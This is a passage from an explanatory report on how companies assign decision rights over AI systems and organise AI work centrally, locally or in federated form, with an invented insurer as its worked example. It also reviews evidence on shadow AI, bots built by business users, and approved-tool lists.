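### A worked example: claims triage at an insurer

The following insurer is invented, and so are its figures. It receives 100,000 claims a year. An AI system reads each one, pays it if it is simple and worth less than £1,000, and passes the rest to a claims handler. It cannot refuse anything. The head of data works in the IT function under the CIO, and the claims operations manager reports to the claims director. The nine decisions could fall like this:

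| Decision | Who decides | Who is consulted | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and framing the use | Claims director | CIO | Claims director |
| Data | Head of data | Senior claims handlers | Head of data |
| Model or vendor | CIO | Claims director | CIO |
| Architecture | CIO | Claims operations manager | CIO |
| Degree of autonomy | Claims director | CIO | Claims director |
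| Release | Claims director and CIO, who must both agree | Risk department | Claims director for payments, CIO for reliable running |
| Monitoring | Claims operations manager | Data scientists in IT | Claims director |
| Change | Head of data | Claims operations manager | Head of data |
| Retirement | Claims director | CIO | Claims director |

In nearly every row, the person who makes the decision is also accountable for it, or reports to the person who is. This avoids the gap between authority and blame that Grover and colleagues found among senior IT executives. The claims director is the business owner, and sets the £1,000 limit because the claims budget covers any mistakes. If the system pays 60,000 claims a year, averaging £400, and 1% are wrong, the insurer loses £240,000. The claims director sees the loss in the accounts and can lower the limit. In MIT CISR's terms, the decision is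 routine.

Now the insurer lets the system refuse claims as well. Suppose it refuses 5,000 a year, and 4% of the refusals are wrong. That makes 200 customers who do not get the £400 they are owed, or £80,000 in all. The sum is smaller, but this time the customers lose it, and in the claims department's accounts it looks like a saving. Some of the 200 will complain. Others will assume that the insurer must be right. The claims director can no longer learn about mistakes from the budget, and has a small financial reason not to go looking for them. Six of the nine rows change:

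| Decision | What changes |
|---|---|
| Data | The claims director now decides and answers, and the head of data is consulted |
| Model or vendor | The CIO still decides, but must also consult the legal department |
| Degree of autonomy | The chief operating officer decides and answers, after consulting the claims director, the CIO and the legal department |
| Release | The risk department must now agree as well |
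| Monitoring | The operations manager must also consult the complaints team |
| Change | The claims director must agree with the head of data, and both answer |

The data decision gets a new owner because the system now learns from past refusals, and only claims staff can say which of those were right. The legal department now has a say in the choice of model because customers will want a reason for a refusal, and some models make it much harder to give one. The decision about the system's autonomy moves up a level, to an executive responsible for complaints as well as claims costs. Retraining on newer claims can now affect whether people get paid, not just how quickly, so the head of data cannot approve it alone.

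The owners of the framing, architecture and retirement decisions do not change, although the CIO will have to store the grounds for every refusal. The chief operating officer might allow some automated refusals and not others. If a policy had lapsed before the accident, the records settle the matter. That decision is consequential in MIT CISR's scheme, because ambiguity is low and the cost of error is high. Whether a leaking roof is storm damage or ordinary wear is open to argument, so that decision is strategic and a person should make it.

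The insurer could also arrive at the second table without anyone choosing to. Suppose the system still passes every doubtful claim to a handler, but adds a note that the claim is probably invalid. Handlers with forty claims to clear in a morning may come to refuse nearly all of those with a note. Schmitt warns of this, citing research in which people who rely on confident-seeming systems lose some of their independent judgement. Officially, the system still has no power to refuse claims, and the claims director still decides how much autonomy it has. The insurer could detect the change from the rate at which staff overrule the model, a figure the OCC wanted bank managers to read in 1997, but only if the operations manager has decided to collect it.

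## Central, local and federated ways of organising AI work

An insurer that has settled who decides what for its claims system must still decide how to organise AI work in other departments, such as marketing, finance and fraud. Each department could hire data scientists, buy software and write its own rules, or one central team could do this for the whole company. The choice between centralising and decentralising applies separately to four things: the staff who build and maintain AI systems, the budget, the shared platforms and the decision rights.

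### Staff, budget, platforms and decision rights

A data scientist may be employed by the claims department but use a platform that IT runs. Another may report to the CIO but spend every day on work the claims director requests. A manager could reasonably call either arrangement "decentralised".

The consultancy ZS surveyed 15 large life sciences companies for *Searching for greater returns with AI*. The article is undated, but its example of a large language model is GPT-3, so it is several years old. About 60% of the companies had begun with a centre of excellence, and the rest with what ZS calls a federated approach, which is closer to a local one. All 15 were dissatisfied, and most thought the other approach would scale better. ZS concluded that companies were confusing ownership, meaning who sets priorities and takes responsibility for the output, with the work itself. It advised them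 to centralise ownership of anything common, such as computing power and general models, and let the units adapt these to particular problems. *Beyond the Data Mesh Illusion* (2026) makes a similar argument about company data, separating where people make decisions from where the tools and skills that support those decisions sit.

Most companies' arrangements resemble one of three models:

| | Central | Local | Federated (hub and spoke) |
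|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | One team | In each unit | Mostly in the units, with a few specialists at the centre |
| Budget | Head office | Each unit | Head office for platforms, units for their own uses |
| Platforms | One shared set | Each unit's own | One shared set |
| Decision rights | The central team chooses methods and ranks the units' requests | Unit heads decide | Units choose uses, the centre sets technical rules |
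| Usual failure | Units queue for the team | Units duplicate work and reuse little | Units and centre disagree about the boundary |

How a company pays for shared services affects how each model fails. If head office funds the central team, projects cost the business units nothing, and together they will ask for more than the team can deliver. If the team can finish eight projects a year and the units ask for fourteen, twelve projects will be waiting after two years, and a new request will take eighteen months to reach the front of the queue. Charging the units would shorten the queue, but they would then compare the price with an outside supplier's, and each unit that left would make the team more expensive for those that stayed.

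In a federated model, head office usually pays for the platform and the units pay for what they build on it. This is harder with AI than with older software, because a language model costs money each time somebody uses it, so head office's bill depends on how much the units use it. Systems that learn also need regular rework. In their review of research on AI and head offices, Depaoli, Sassi and Sorrentino ask whether headquarters or the units should pay for this rework. *Disruptive Technology's Transfer Between Organizational Units* (Depaoli, Sassi and Sorrentino, 2024) treats it as a design choice that companies have to make.

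In the local model, units don't have to wait in a queue for AI work, but none has a reason to build a system that another unit could use. In an interview study of large organisations, *Enterprise Architecture as a Dynamic Capability for Scalable and Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), one employee described units that built AI on their own and did not share what they learned. Another said that in practice "we don't have much influence" over what the units spent money on or built. If four units each buy a tool that reads scanned letters, the company pays for and maintains four tools that do the same job.

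A federated model can have both problems, because units may wait for the centre to add a feature to the platform or give up and build around it. *Beyond the Data Mesh Illusion* proposes shortening the wait by having the central team write down its definitions and methods in a form that an AI coding assistant can find and apply. A unit's staff could then use some of the team's expertise without taking up its time. The proposal comes with no measurements and does not count the costs of redefining jobs and retraining people.

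### What pushes a company one way or the other

Companies have moved IT back and forth between central departments and business units for about sixty years. Large computers drew the work into central departments in the late 1960s (Brown and Grant, 2005, *Framing the Frameworks*). IT drifted towards the units in the 1980s and back in the 1990s. Mary Lacity, who studies information systems at the University of Arkansas, sees the same movement today with cloud computing and AI. Her *Who Should Control Your IT Systems* (2026) advises companies to centralise what they must standardise and distribute what benefits from local ownership.

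Researchers first looked for single factors that would predict how a company would organise its IT. According to Brown and Grant's review, most studies found that centralised companies also centralised IT, although one found no link. Tavakolian's survey of 52 large organisations linked central IT to cautious competitive strategies. Ahituv and colleagues studied 303 organisations in Israel and found no significant effect of industry. Company size mattered little in most studies. By 2005 researchers agreed that no structure was best for every company.

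One reason for the weak results is that a company faces several pressures at once. Sambamurthy and Zmud (1999), in *Arrangements for information technology governance*, divided these situations into three kinds. In the first, the pressures reinforce each other because they all favour the same arrangement. An insurer with a single product, a low-cost strategy and a strong head office, for example, has strong reasons to centralise. In the second, the pressures conflict, as when head office wants one view of each customer but the units sell to very different people. Companies in this position tend to adopt a federal arrangement. In the third, one pressure overrides the others. A unit whose managers know nothing about technology may be unable to run its own systems, however independent it is in other matters.

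Sambamurthy and Zmud supported the theory with case studies of eight firms. But if a researcher decides which pressure dominated after seeing what the company did, the theory can explain any outcome. It is useful for prediction only if somebody ranks the pressures beforehand.

Brown and Magill made more specific predictions, for one type of work and one business unit at a time. In Brown and Magill (1998), in *Reconceptualizing the Context-Design Issue for the Information Systems Function*, the work is systems development, the closest older equivalent to building AI systems. Four things determine whether the centre or the unit should lead, or whether they should compromise:

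- the unit's own business strategy
- whether IT is strategically important to the unit
- how much the unit's managers know about IT
- the level at which the company is looking for gains from sharing IT between units

Two departments of the same insurer can need different arrangements. A travel insurance unit that sells through a phone app, under managers who have run software teams, has a good case for its own AI staff, while the pensions unit may not. *Examining the Emergence of Hybrid IS Governance Solutions* (Brown, 1997) studied a single company that handed systems development to some of its units but not to others. Brown tested six characteristics, and four predicted the difference: how the unit made decisions, how independent it was, its competitive strategy and the stability of its industry. The amount of information in the unit's products did not predict it, which is a reason not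 to assume that data-heavy departments should run their own AI.

Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2020), in *Centralization and Decentralization Decisions*, repeated Sambamurthy and Zmud's analysis with data on US state governments. Their results supported the older division into central, decentralised and federal forms, but they found more centralisation than in the 1990s. They attributed this to differences between the public and private sectors and to changes in IT architecture.

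A federal structure may not be enough for good IT performance. In the standard federal form, corporate IT decides on infrastructure, while IT staff and managers in the divisions decide on applications and development. *Information technology governance by design* (Peterson, O'Callaghan and Ribbers, 2000) compared six Dutch financial companies and found that this allocation was not in itself associated with better performance. The companies that performed well also had stronger ways of coordinating the two sides, such as joint committees, regular discussion and a shared understanding of plans. Six companies in one country are a small sample, but the result is plausible, since dividing authority among more people gives them more to coordinate.

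### The argument that AI favours the centre

Brown and Magill took what a unit's managers know as given. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI will move much of that knowledge out of the unit, and that control will tend to move with it. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner could run an economy, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among the people on the spot, who often cannot put it into words.

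The model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the head office of a café chain and the managers of two cafés. They first agree who will own the cafés. Each then decides how much effort to put in, for example into learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can fully specify this effort. Finally, they divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over every order in which the parties could have joined. Ownership matters because people work harder when they expect to keep more of the proceeds.

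Let $v$ be the value a manager's extra effort adds when the manager works with headquarters and one café. If headquarters directs both cafés together, the effort adds $\lambda v$, where $\lambda$ is at least 1. A manager who owned the café and fell out with headquarters could still get $\alpha v$ alone, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1.

Three parties can join in six orders. In one of the six, the manager joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In three, the manager joins before headquarters, and is worth something at that point only if the manager owns a café. In the remaining two, everyone else is already there and ownership makes no difference. So the part of the manager's incentive that depends on ownership is $\lambda v/6$ if headquarters owns the cafés, and $v/6 + \alpha v/2$ if the managers do. The first is larger when

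$$\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$$

If a manager could get 20% of the value alone, coordination has to make the manager's effort at least 60% more valuable before central ownership is better on this count. Headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it owns the cafés, so central ownership can sometimes be better even when coordination adds less than that.

Hayek's point about local knowledge restricts what headquarters can own. Suppose that a café is worthless without knowledge of local tastes, and that this knowledge exists only in the manager's head. Headquarters then gains nothing by owning the café, and its ownership gives the manager less reason to learn. Local ownership is therefore better, however large $\lambda$ is.

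Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI removes this restriction. It makes old paper records searchable, extracts know-how from transcripts of experts at work and finds patterns that nobody on site could see. Once headquarters can hold the knowledge, it can own both the knowledge and the café, and the first condition applies again.

AI also lets the centre handle more at once. With $N$ managers and a headquarters that can process only $K$ of their cafés, central ownership is better if

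$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

In the earlier example of ten cafés and $\alpha$ of 0.2, $\lambda$ must exceed about 2.5 if headquarters can keep track of only five cafés. If AI lets it keep track of all ten, $\lambda$ of about 1.25 is enough.

The conclusion depends on the assumptions that the units' decisions affect one another, that local knowledge can be recorded, and that AI can do all the cognitive work people can do. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig name several conditions that would still favour local control. A model may have too little data on rare cases, and people may be better at reading a customer's face or voice. Some decisions must be made faster than a message can reach the centre. Privacy law may stop a company from pooling its data, and other laws may require a human professional to decide. Customers may want a person in charge. Local managers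 may also do better in turbulent periods, when fast reactions matter most.

Local decision-making may also become the better choice if the centre's own knowledge becomes easy to copy, unless the units' decisions depend closely on one another. This is especially relevant to IT departments, because a claims manager with a good coding assistant has some of the expertise that used to belong to IT.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's examples of centralisation are mostly retail chains. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops by satellite from 1987, and managers at its headquarters chose what each one stocked. These companies had many similar shops, so a good decision in one was probably good in hundreds. An insurer's claims and marketing departments have much less in common. Authority in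 these examples also went to a head office, which is not necessarily the IT department. If the argument is right, a claims director might lose authority to the chief operating officer rather than to the CIO.

Depaoli and colleagues report doubts from a survey and interviews with senior headquarters managers. Extra data may not improve decisions at the centre if staff collected it carelessly or nobody there can interpret it. Headquarters may still lack the units' unwritten knowledge, and units may compete harder for its attention when it controls more of the money. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig answer the second doubt by arguing that AI will write this knowledge down. They address the other doubts less well, because AI cannot recover details that staff never recorded, and the managers in their model choose only how hard to work, whereas real managers can also lobby.

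### From scattered experiments to federation

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Moving Beyond Islands of Experimentation to AI Everywhere* reports on ten established market leaders that had used AI for three to eight years, in industries from banking and insurance to cars and medicines. The companies generally began with "islands of experimentation", small specialised teams working on separate problems. They then brought the work together in a centre of excellence. Only a few moved on to a federation, which keeps shared knowledge, systems and tools at the centre and places skilled staff in the business units.

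A sales tool at one pharmaceutical company is a typical example of how the local model fails. The tool, which predicted the best next action for sales staff, worked in one country, but the company was so decentralised that an attempt to launch it in another failed. With so few users, the tool never earned enough to justify its cost, and the company cancelled it.

The article is undated and is best read as history. The experiments it covers typically used models trained on narrow data to solve one problem, which made them hard to reuse. A unit that starts today with a vendor's general language model has a tool that other units can use almost at once. The old reason for building a centre, that only a few people in the company could make a model, is also weaker now.

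Later research supports the early steps but makes the last one seem less final. *Managing AI* (Huber, 2024), a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, reconstructs the history of AI at three global companies, called Red, Blue and Green in the thesis. All three began working with AI between 2012 and 2015. Huber used company documents, press reports and interviews with executives and staff from headquarters and the business departments.

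Blue, a manufacturer, created a central data team in its first year, but its departments ignored most of the team's services and built their own systems. Three years later, Blue adopted an AI-focused product strategy and set up a new central team to coordinate the departments and give them targets. By the seventh year, the departments had enough skilled people to work independently again. At Green, which has several divisions in unrelated industries, the divisions sold AI services to customers before head office had a common plan. A new chief technology officer then chose the best of their platforms as the base for all the others. By the time of the interviews, the divisions were building up their own data science teams.

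Red sells consumer goods and outsources its production. Its analytics work began with a push from top management, and its central data team then moved from one executive to another as leaders left. The pandemic also diverted attention to the online shop. In the sixth year, a new strategy moved the work to the chief operating officer to make analytics part of everyday business processes.

Huber found that AI work moved from local to central control and back in all three cases. Duplicated effort and poor returns built support for centralising, and a new strategy or a change among senior executives often triggered the move. Control moved back once the departments had learned enough to find the central team slow, which some interviewees saw as a sign of success. Huber expects the cycle to restart when the technology changes, so there is reason to doubt that any company has found a permanent structure.

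Three market-leading companies that agreed to talk cannot show how common the pattern is. Huber also surveyed a larger group of organisations. Those that let more people outside head office take part in AI decisions tried AI in more areas, although his model explained only 10 to 16% of the variation. In organisations with more than 1,000 employees, board involvement seemed to reduce how deeply AI was built into their main processes in the early years, increase it after seven to ten years, and reduce it again later. This would fit the three company histories, but the margins of error were so wide that the result could easily be chance.

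The consultancy BCG recommends a similar path in a 2026 article on what it calls AI hubs. In the first of four phases, the hub employs almost all the AI staff and delivers the projects, while the units set priorities. In the second, the units lead more of the projects and share staff with the hub. In the third, they own and deliver their systems, while the hub sets standards and monitors. The last phase, in which AI agents run work across departments, is a long-term goal for most companies.

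BCG's path is meant to skip the scattered experiments, or at least keep them short. BCG warns that a very decentralised start fragments the work, and that waiting too long to hand over ownership creates a bottleneck at the centre. One of its clients, a medical technology company, began with a hub of about 15 people and halved the time needed to bring new AI uses into service, but BCG doesn't say what happened at similar companies without a hub.

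### MIT CISR's four operating models

The MIT centre behind the 2002 survey has also studied how companies now organise IT as a whole. *Enterprise IT Operating Models in the AI Era* (Thorogood and Woerner, 2025) sorts companies by how fast they need to innovate and by how far strong IT leadership makes their units share and reuse technology. Rating companies high or low on each measure gives four models.

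| Model | Share of enterprises | Operations on shared platforms | Revenue from products under three years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy Modernizer (slow, little sharing) | 33% | 53% | 37% |
| Creative Sprinter (fast, little sharing) | 16% | 70% | 49% |
| Efficient Builder (slow, much sharing) | 18% | 65% | 54% |
| Adaptive Innovator (fast, much sharing) | 33% | 80% | 71% |

A Legacy Modernizer is close to the local model. Thorogood and Woerner's example is a mining group whose businesses extract different materials in different countries, so each makes most of its own technology decisions. Bupa, a health insurance and care company, is a Creative Sprinter. Each of its regions has its own IT unit, and the regions share measures and copy one another's successful experiments. The Australian utility Hunter Water is an Efficient Builder. Its central IT manages almost everything, although the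 utility is moving towards having IT and business managers run its platforms together. The brewer Heineken is an Adaptive Innovator, the closest of the four to a federation. It has a common digital core and forty shared business platforms, and its business functions lead experiments with new technology.

Thorogood and Woerner conclude that innovation works better with strong IT leadership and reuse, whatever the speed of the industry. In both the slow and fast groups in the table, companies that share more earn a larger part of their revenue from new products, which fits this conclusion. They say companies should ask how strongly to promote reuse, rather than whether to centralise IT.

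The way the study grouped companies weakens its comparison. It drew its two scales from 39 interviews at 30 companies, using GPT-5 to summarise the transcripts and suggest what lay behind the changes. It then placed 152 enterprises on the scales using three survey measures per scale. The sharing scale includes the percentage of applications that are shared and standard. A company with many shared applications will almost inevitably run more of its operations on shared platforms, so the platforms column mostly repeats how the study sorted the companies.

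The revenue column has the same problem to a lesser degree. The speed scale includes the percentage of employees with innovation goals, and companies that give many people such goals are likely to have more new products. This does not explain why Efficient Builders, which rank low on that scale, earn more from new products than Creative Sprinters. That comparison is the best evidence here for sharing, but it rests on the two smallest groups, about 27 and 24 companies. The sharing scale also includes companies' own ratings of how effective their reuse is, and successful companies may rate themselves generously. Successful products could also give companies the money to build good platforms, rather than the platforms leading to the successful products.

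MIT CISR's member organisations fund its research, and Bupa and Hunter Water are both listed as sponsors. The funding doesn't affect the survey percentages, but the examples from these two organisations are not independent reviews.

### Whether AI belongs in the IT function

In *Most Companies Have AI Ownership Backwards* (May 2026), the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal argues that most companies made a mistake by giving AI to IT. It cites an estimate by MIT's Project NANDA that 95% of corporate AI pilots have no measurable effect on profit, and blames the way companies are organised. The consultancy argues that AI pays off when a business changes how it works, and that "businesses aren't transformed by IT". It wants business units to define the uses of AI, choose the measures of success and answer for the outcomes.

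The 95% figure does not show that IT ownership causes failure, because it does not compare pilots that IT owned with pilots that business units owned. If 95% of both failed, moving pilots to business units would achieve nothing. The reasoning about who can change how people work is better. Ross and Weill made the same point in 2002, when they put a business sponsor in charge of a project's benefits.

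BCG seems to take the opposite side, since it wants one hub with explicit authority over all of a company's AI. But the hub need not belong to IT, and could report to the CIO, the finance chief, the head of strategy, the head of human resources or the chief executive, depending on what the company expects from AI. BCG also says that revenue at the companies it rates as most advanced with AI grows 1.7 times as fast as at laggards, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a hub.

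Much of this dispute disappears because Alvarez & Marsal mainly discuss accountability and the choice of uses, while BCG mainly discusses staff, platforms and standards. A company could follow both, as One New Zealand does when its units frame each use and a central team builds it on a common platform. They disagree about the early years. BCG would have a central team lead delivery, with the units supplying priorities, until the units have learned how to do it. Alvarez & Marsal would make the units accountable from the start. A unit that answers for a system built by people it doesn't manage is in the position that Grover and colleagues found so damaging for IT executives, with the roles reversed. It may also have nobody yet who can tell whether the system works.

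Both firms sell advice on reorganising companies, so neither has much reason to conclude that the present arrangement is good enough.

### IBM's 36% figure

IBM's *CAIOs Key to AI Success* (2025), a press release of 15 July, states that organisations can get a 36% higher return on AI when a chief AI officer runs a central or hub-and-spoke model rather than a decentralised one. The full report, IBM Institute for Business Value's *Solving the AI ROI puzzle* (2025), recommends that chief AI officers "lead the charge" to centralise.

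The IBM Institute for Business Value's web page for the study, *Chief AI Officers cut through complexity to create new paths to value*, reports that IBM contacted more than 2,300 organisations in early 2025 and that 26% of them had a chief AI officer. The researchers surveyed 624 chief AI officers, whom they selected to cover particular countries and industries rather than at random. The 36% comparison therefore excludes organisations without a chief AI officer, and the executives who reported the returns were also responsible for them.

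Several of the report's authors work for IBM, including senior people in its consulting and technology businesses. IBM sells AI software and consulting, and the report links to both. Another author directs the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence, which oversees the choice of chief AI officers across Dubai's government.

The return is hard to interpret because IBM doesn't give the actual figure for either group. A 36% advantage could mean 13.6% instead of 10%, or 1.36% instead of 1%. In the same survey, 68% of the chief AI officers said they start AI projects even if they cannot measure the effects. "Central" is vague too. The average officer has a team of five, far too few to do all of a large company's AI work, while 61% control the AI budget. Many of these companies may centralise money and decisions but keep most of the staff elsewhere.

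The biggest problem is that, in IBM's own figures, the decentralised model was much more common among beginners, which may well earn less from AI however they organise it. Among organisations with a pilot in just one function, 40% had a decentralised model, 17% a central one and 27% hub and spoke. Among those that had spread AI across functions and units, the shares were 10%, 30% and 40%.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. It has 100 organisations at each stage, and AI returns 5% in a pilot and 10% at scale under every operating model. The decentralised group has 40 organisations earning 5% and 10 earning 10%, an average of 6%. The central and hub-and-spoke group has 44 earning 5% and 70 earning 10%, an average of about 8.1%. Its return is about a third higher, close to IBM's figure, even though the operating model has no effect in the example.

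Central models may help companies get beyond pilots, in which case part of the 36% would be a real effect. IBM reports that officers with such models move twice as many pilots into production. But IBM questioned each organisation only once, so it cannot tell whether the companies centralised first and then expanded, or expanded first and centralised to cope. Huber traced three companies over several years and found both sequences.

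## AI that business units build, buy or use without IT

Central, local and federated models all apply to AI that a company knows it has, but much of the AI that people use at work comes in without the company's knowledge. At the insurer, a claims handler might paste a surveyor's report into a public chatbot, using a personal account, to get a summary. The marketing department might renew its design software and find that the new version also writes copy. Someone in motor claims might use a no-code tool to build a bot that copies policy numbers between screens, and later connect it to a language model so that it also sorts incoming emails.

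A business unit that builds, buys or uses AI without IT has exercised a decision right that nobody gave it. In the 2002 survey, CIOs reported anarchy in no more than 3% of enterprises for any type of IT decision, but CIOs can report only what they know about. Klotz, Kopper and colleagues (2019) point out in *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* that CIOs vastly underestimate how much unapproved technology their companies contain.

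### Who knows about a system, and who maintains it

*Shadow IT and Business-Managed IT* (Kopper, Fürstenau and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes shadow IT from business-managed IT, two concepts that earlier researchers had often lumped together. Shadow IT is hardware, software or services that a unit or employee buys, builds or runs without the IT function's agreement or knowledge. In business-managed IT, a unit buys, builds or runs them openly, either with the IT function's agreement or by splitting the tasks with it. Shadow AI is shadow IT that uses AI.

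The same technology can be shadow AI or business-managed IT. The motor claims bot is shadow AI while only its builder and a few colleagues know about it, and becomes business-managed IT once the IT function knows about it and agrees to it. Software vendors use the term "citizen development" when non-programmers build systems. The term describes only how a system was built, so such a system can belong to either category.

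| | Who knows of it | Who maintains it | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow AI | The people who use it | Those people, or a supplier with no contract with the insurer | A handler's personal chatbot account |
| Business-managed IT | The unit and the IT function | The unit, or both under an agreed split | A fraud-scoring service that the fraud team buys and runs, after IT has checked its security |
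| A bot or agent built by a non-programmer | Sometimes only the builder, sometimes IT as well | Usually the builder | The motor claims bot |

AI inside bought software is harder to classify. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Bring Your Own AI* mentions Microsoft and Adobe among the suppliers that now embed generative AI in their products. The insurer's IT staff may have approved the marketing department's design software years ago and know who uses it, but not that it now sends draft brochures to a language model. The supplier maintains the feature, and nobody at the insurer chose to add it.

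Klotz and colleagues reviewed 107 works on shadow and business-managed IT, published between 2000 and August 2018, and counted how many mentioned each cause. Poor understanding between IT and the business unit came up in 41%, as did shortcomings in the official systems, while only 21% mentioned a slow IT function. These percentages mainly reflect what researchers chose to write about. A blog post, *Enterprise AI Looks Bleak, But Employee AI Looks Bright* (2025), puts much more weight on slowness. It argues that AI tools change so quickly that a company without continual review ends up offering its staff last year's models, which they don't use. It also says that people can't be bothered to switch accounts before asking a question, which is probably just as common a reason.

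When a company discovers a hidden system, it has to decide whether to keep it and, if so, who should run it. Klotz and colleagues found support for handing a system to IT when it is critical to the company, raises serious security concerns or has become too much work for the unit. The unit can keep a system that is limited in scope or takes specialist business knowledge to run. In intermediate cases, the two can split the tasks, with IT providing the platform, managing the risks and helping to build the system, while the unit defines what it should do and often designs it.

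### How much of it there is

Surveys of unapproved AI use give very different figures, largely because they count different things. Gartner surveyed 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries in the first quarter of 2026. According to Dynamic Business, 88% of employees whose companies gave them AI tools also used personal AI tools for work.

A 2025 survey by 1Password, which sells password and security software, found a much lower rate. Of 5,200 knowledge workers, 27% had used AI tools their employer had not approved, according to Particle News' *Shadow AI becomes second largest shadow IT risk at work*. Although 73% said their employers encouraged them to experiment, 37% did not always follow their company's AI policy. According to Fortune (2025), MIT's Project NANDA found that workers at more than 90% of companies use personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks, while only 40% of companies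 have official subscriptions.

All three figures could describe the same company. Suppose it has 1,000 office staff, 600 of whom have an AI tool from the company, and 88% of those 600, or 528 people, also use a personal one. The company's policy may allow personal accounts for public information, so perhaps only 270 of the 528, or 27% of all staff, use something the company has not approved. Project NANDA would count the company once, even if only a handful of people had used a chatbot.

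*Employees are bringing their own AI tools to work* (Constable, 2025) repeats 2024 Microsoft data showing that 78% of AI users at larger companies, and nearly 80% at small and medium-sized ones, bring their own tools. These percentages exclude people who didn't use AI at work, though they are often read as shares of all staff.

The 27% is closer to what the insurer needs to know because it concerns approval. It may be too low, since some people will not admit to breaking a rule. It also groups the handler who shortens an email with the one who pastes in a customer's medical history. Workers in 1Password's survey reported both kinds of use, including summarising customer calls, analysing company and customer data, and helping review job applicants.

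### Bots at a Fortune 200 company

Chatbot surveys provide little evidence on whether systems built by business users work. The best evidence concerns process-automation bots. A plain bot uses a company's existing software much as a clerk would, opening screens, copying fields and pressing buttons according to fixed rules. Intelligent process automation adds AI, for example to read scanned documents, and process mining, which reconstructs how work flows through a company from its systems' records.

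In *AI Governance and the Decentralization of Technology Production* (Information Systems Research), Kathuria, Karhade and colleagues worked with a Fortune 200 multinational to study bots that business users build. They thought these bots would strain existing theories of IT governance, which had mostly dealt with who makes decisions about technology. With these bots, business users also produce the technology, the AI parts learn and adapt, and a bot's range of tasks keeps growing after its release.

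The team interpreted material from the company, looked for patterns across projects, and then worked out which explanations best accounted for them. The resulting framework describes each project by its governance, the business process it automates and its technology. The team judged success by utilisation, roughly whether the organisation uses the bot, and repeatability, roughly whether the organisation can repeat what the project achieved.

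Their first finding goes against the usual argument for centralising. Projects that the centre mandated did poorly, especially when the bot needed users' involvement after release. At the insurer, this would be a bot that head office orders for every claims team and that asks a handler whenever a form looks odd. The handlers had no part in choosing the bot, but it depends on their cooperation every day.

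Projects that business users started and developed themselves did well, but they performed badly when the bot shared its work with people and contained little AI. The likely reason, though this is a guess, is that a bot with fixed rules must pass every unusual case to a person, and the person who built it must keep adding rules. More AI would let the bot handle some of those cases itself.

Kathuria and colleagues present these findings as propositions, drawn from one company's experience, that other researchers still have to test elsewhere. They conclude that companies should ask who builds and deploys the system, how much AI it contains and what happens to it after release, as well as whether the centre or the units decide.

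Baruri, a member of the team, had already written a thesis on automation projects at what appears to be the same company. *Critical Success Factors Impacting Intelligent Process Automation* analysed 176 banking and finance projects and included interviews with five people who worked in the field. It measured staff savings, process efficiency and accuracy, so its results don't directly measure utilisation or repeatability, but they are an example of the evidence a study like this can offer.

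Baruri used decision trees, which find the characteristic that best separates projects with good results from those with bad ones, split the projects on it, and then split each group again. For accuracy, the first split was between projects that executives had ordered and those that came from the people who ran the process. Bots from the second group tended to have accuracy above 95%, whether they ran alone or shared the work with people. Bots that executives had ordered did well if they ran alone, but tended to have accuracy under 80% if people had to take part. The later paper has the same pattern, with orders from above failing mainly where the bot needed users to take part.

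The trees predict only moderately well. On projects held back for testing, the tree for accuracy was wrong 28% of the time, compared with 41% for guessing "high" for every project. The tree for process efficiency was wrong 47% of the time, compared with 64% for the best single guess. A manager who used the tree to choose between two projects would still often choose wrongly.

Harder work does not seem to explain why executives' projects did worse. The complexity of a process, measured mainly by its number of steps, had almost no correlation with where the idea came from (0.05). It was related to who carried out the project, which suggests that technical teams got the more complicated processes. Comparisons between business-built and IT-built bots are therefore less safe than comparisons between ideas from above and from below. AI was also rare. Going by the percentages in the thesis, only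 about 24 of the 176 projects used it. (The counts printed beside those percentages don't match, and seem to belong to another row of the table.)

A study of one company can show that a mechanism exists and that a central mandate can fail for reasons other than bad technology, but not how often this happens. The company in Baruri's thesis sells IT services and automation. It had already delivered more than 2,000 such projects for banks, retailers and others, and it kept the records Baruri used to code success. An insurer whose claims staff have never built a bot might get worse results. The bots mostly handled structured office work. An agent that writes to customers can be heavily used and perfectly repeatable while giving wrong answers, and neither of the paper's two outcomes would detect the errors.

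### Bans and lists of approved tools

Samsung, Verizon and JPMorgan Chase banned or limited public chatbots, according to PYMNTS's *How to Manage Risks When Employees Use AI Secretly for Work*. MIT CISR advises against bans, based on research with more than 70 data and technology executives from 50 organisations between late 2023 and August 2024. Nick van der Meulen, one of its researchers, argues in MIT Sloan's *What leaders should know about 'bring your own AI'* that staff would respond to a ban by using personal devices and hidden accounts, making the risk "harder to detect and manage".

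That is plausible, but the evidence comes from executives describing staff they can't fully observe. To test it, researchers would have to compare similar companies with and without a ban, and ask their staff.

MIT CISR's *How to Manage the Two Faces of GenAI* (2024) distinguishes general tools, which individuals use to do their own work faster, from solutions, which a company builds to change a process or product at scale. Staff bring their own tools, so those need guidance more than project management. For these tools, the researchers recommend written rules, training and a set of approved products from trusted vendors. A team from several departments tests new products and tells IT which are worth having.

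The animal health company Zoetis set up an internal app store where employees apply for licences to AI tools, find guides and training videos, read the company's policies and describe how they have used the tools. Zoetis uses these descriptions to judge which licences are worth paying for.

An approved list leaves a lot of AI use uncontrolled. Gartner's 88% figure covers only people who already had company tools, so giving staff an official product does not stop them using their own. Klotz and colleagues cite a similar result from before generative AI, in which people who used shadow systems rated the official system just as useful as non-users did. The researchers who ran that study doubted that improving the official system would change much. A list also does not cover AI that a supplier adds to an approved product, unless the contract requires the supplier to tell the company.

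### A central gateway at Fontys

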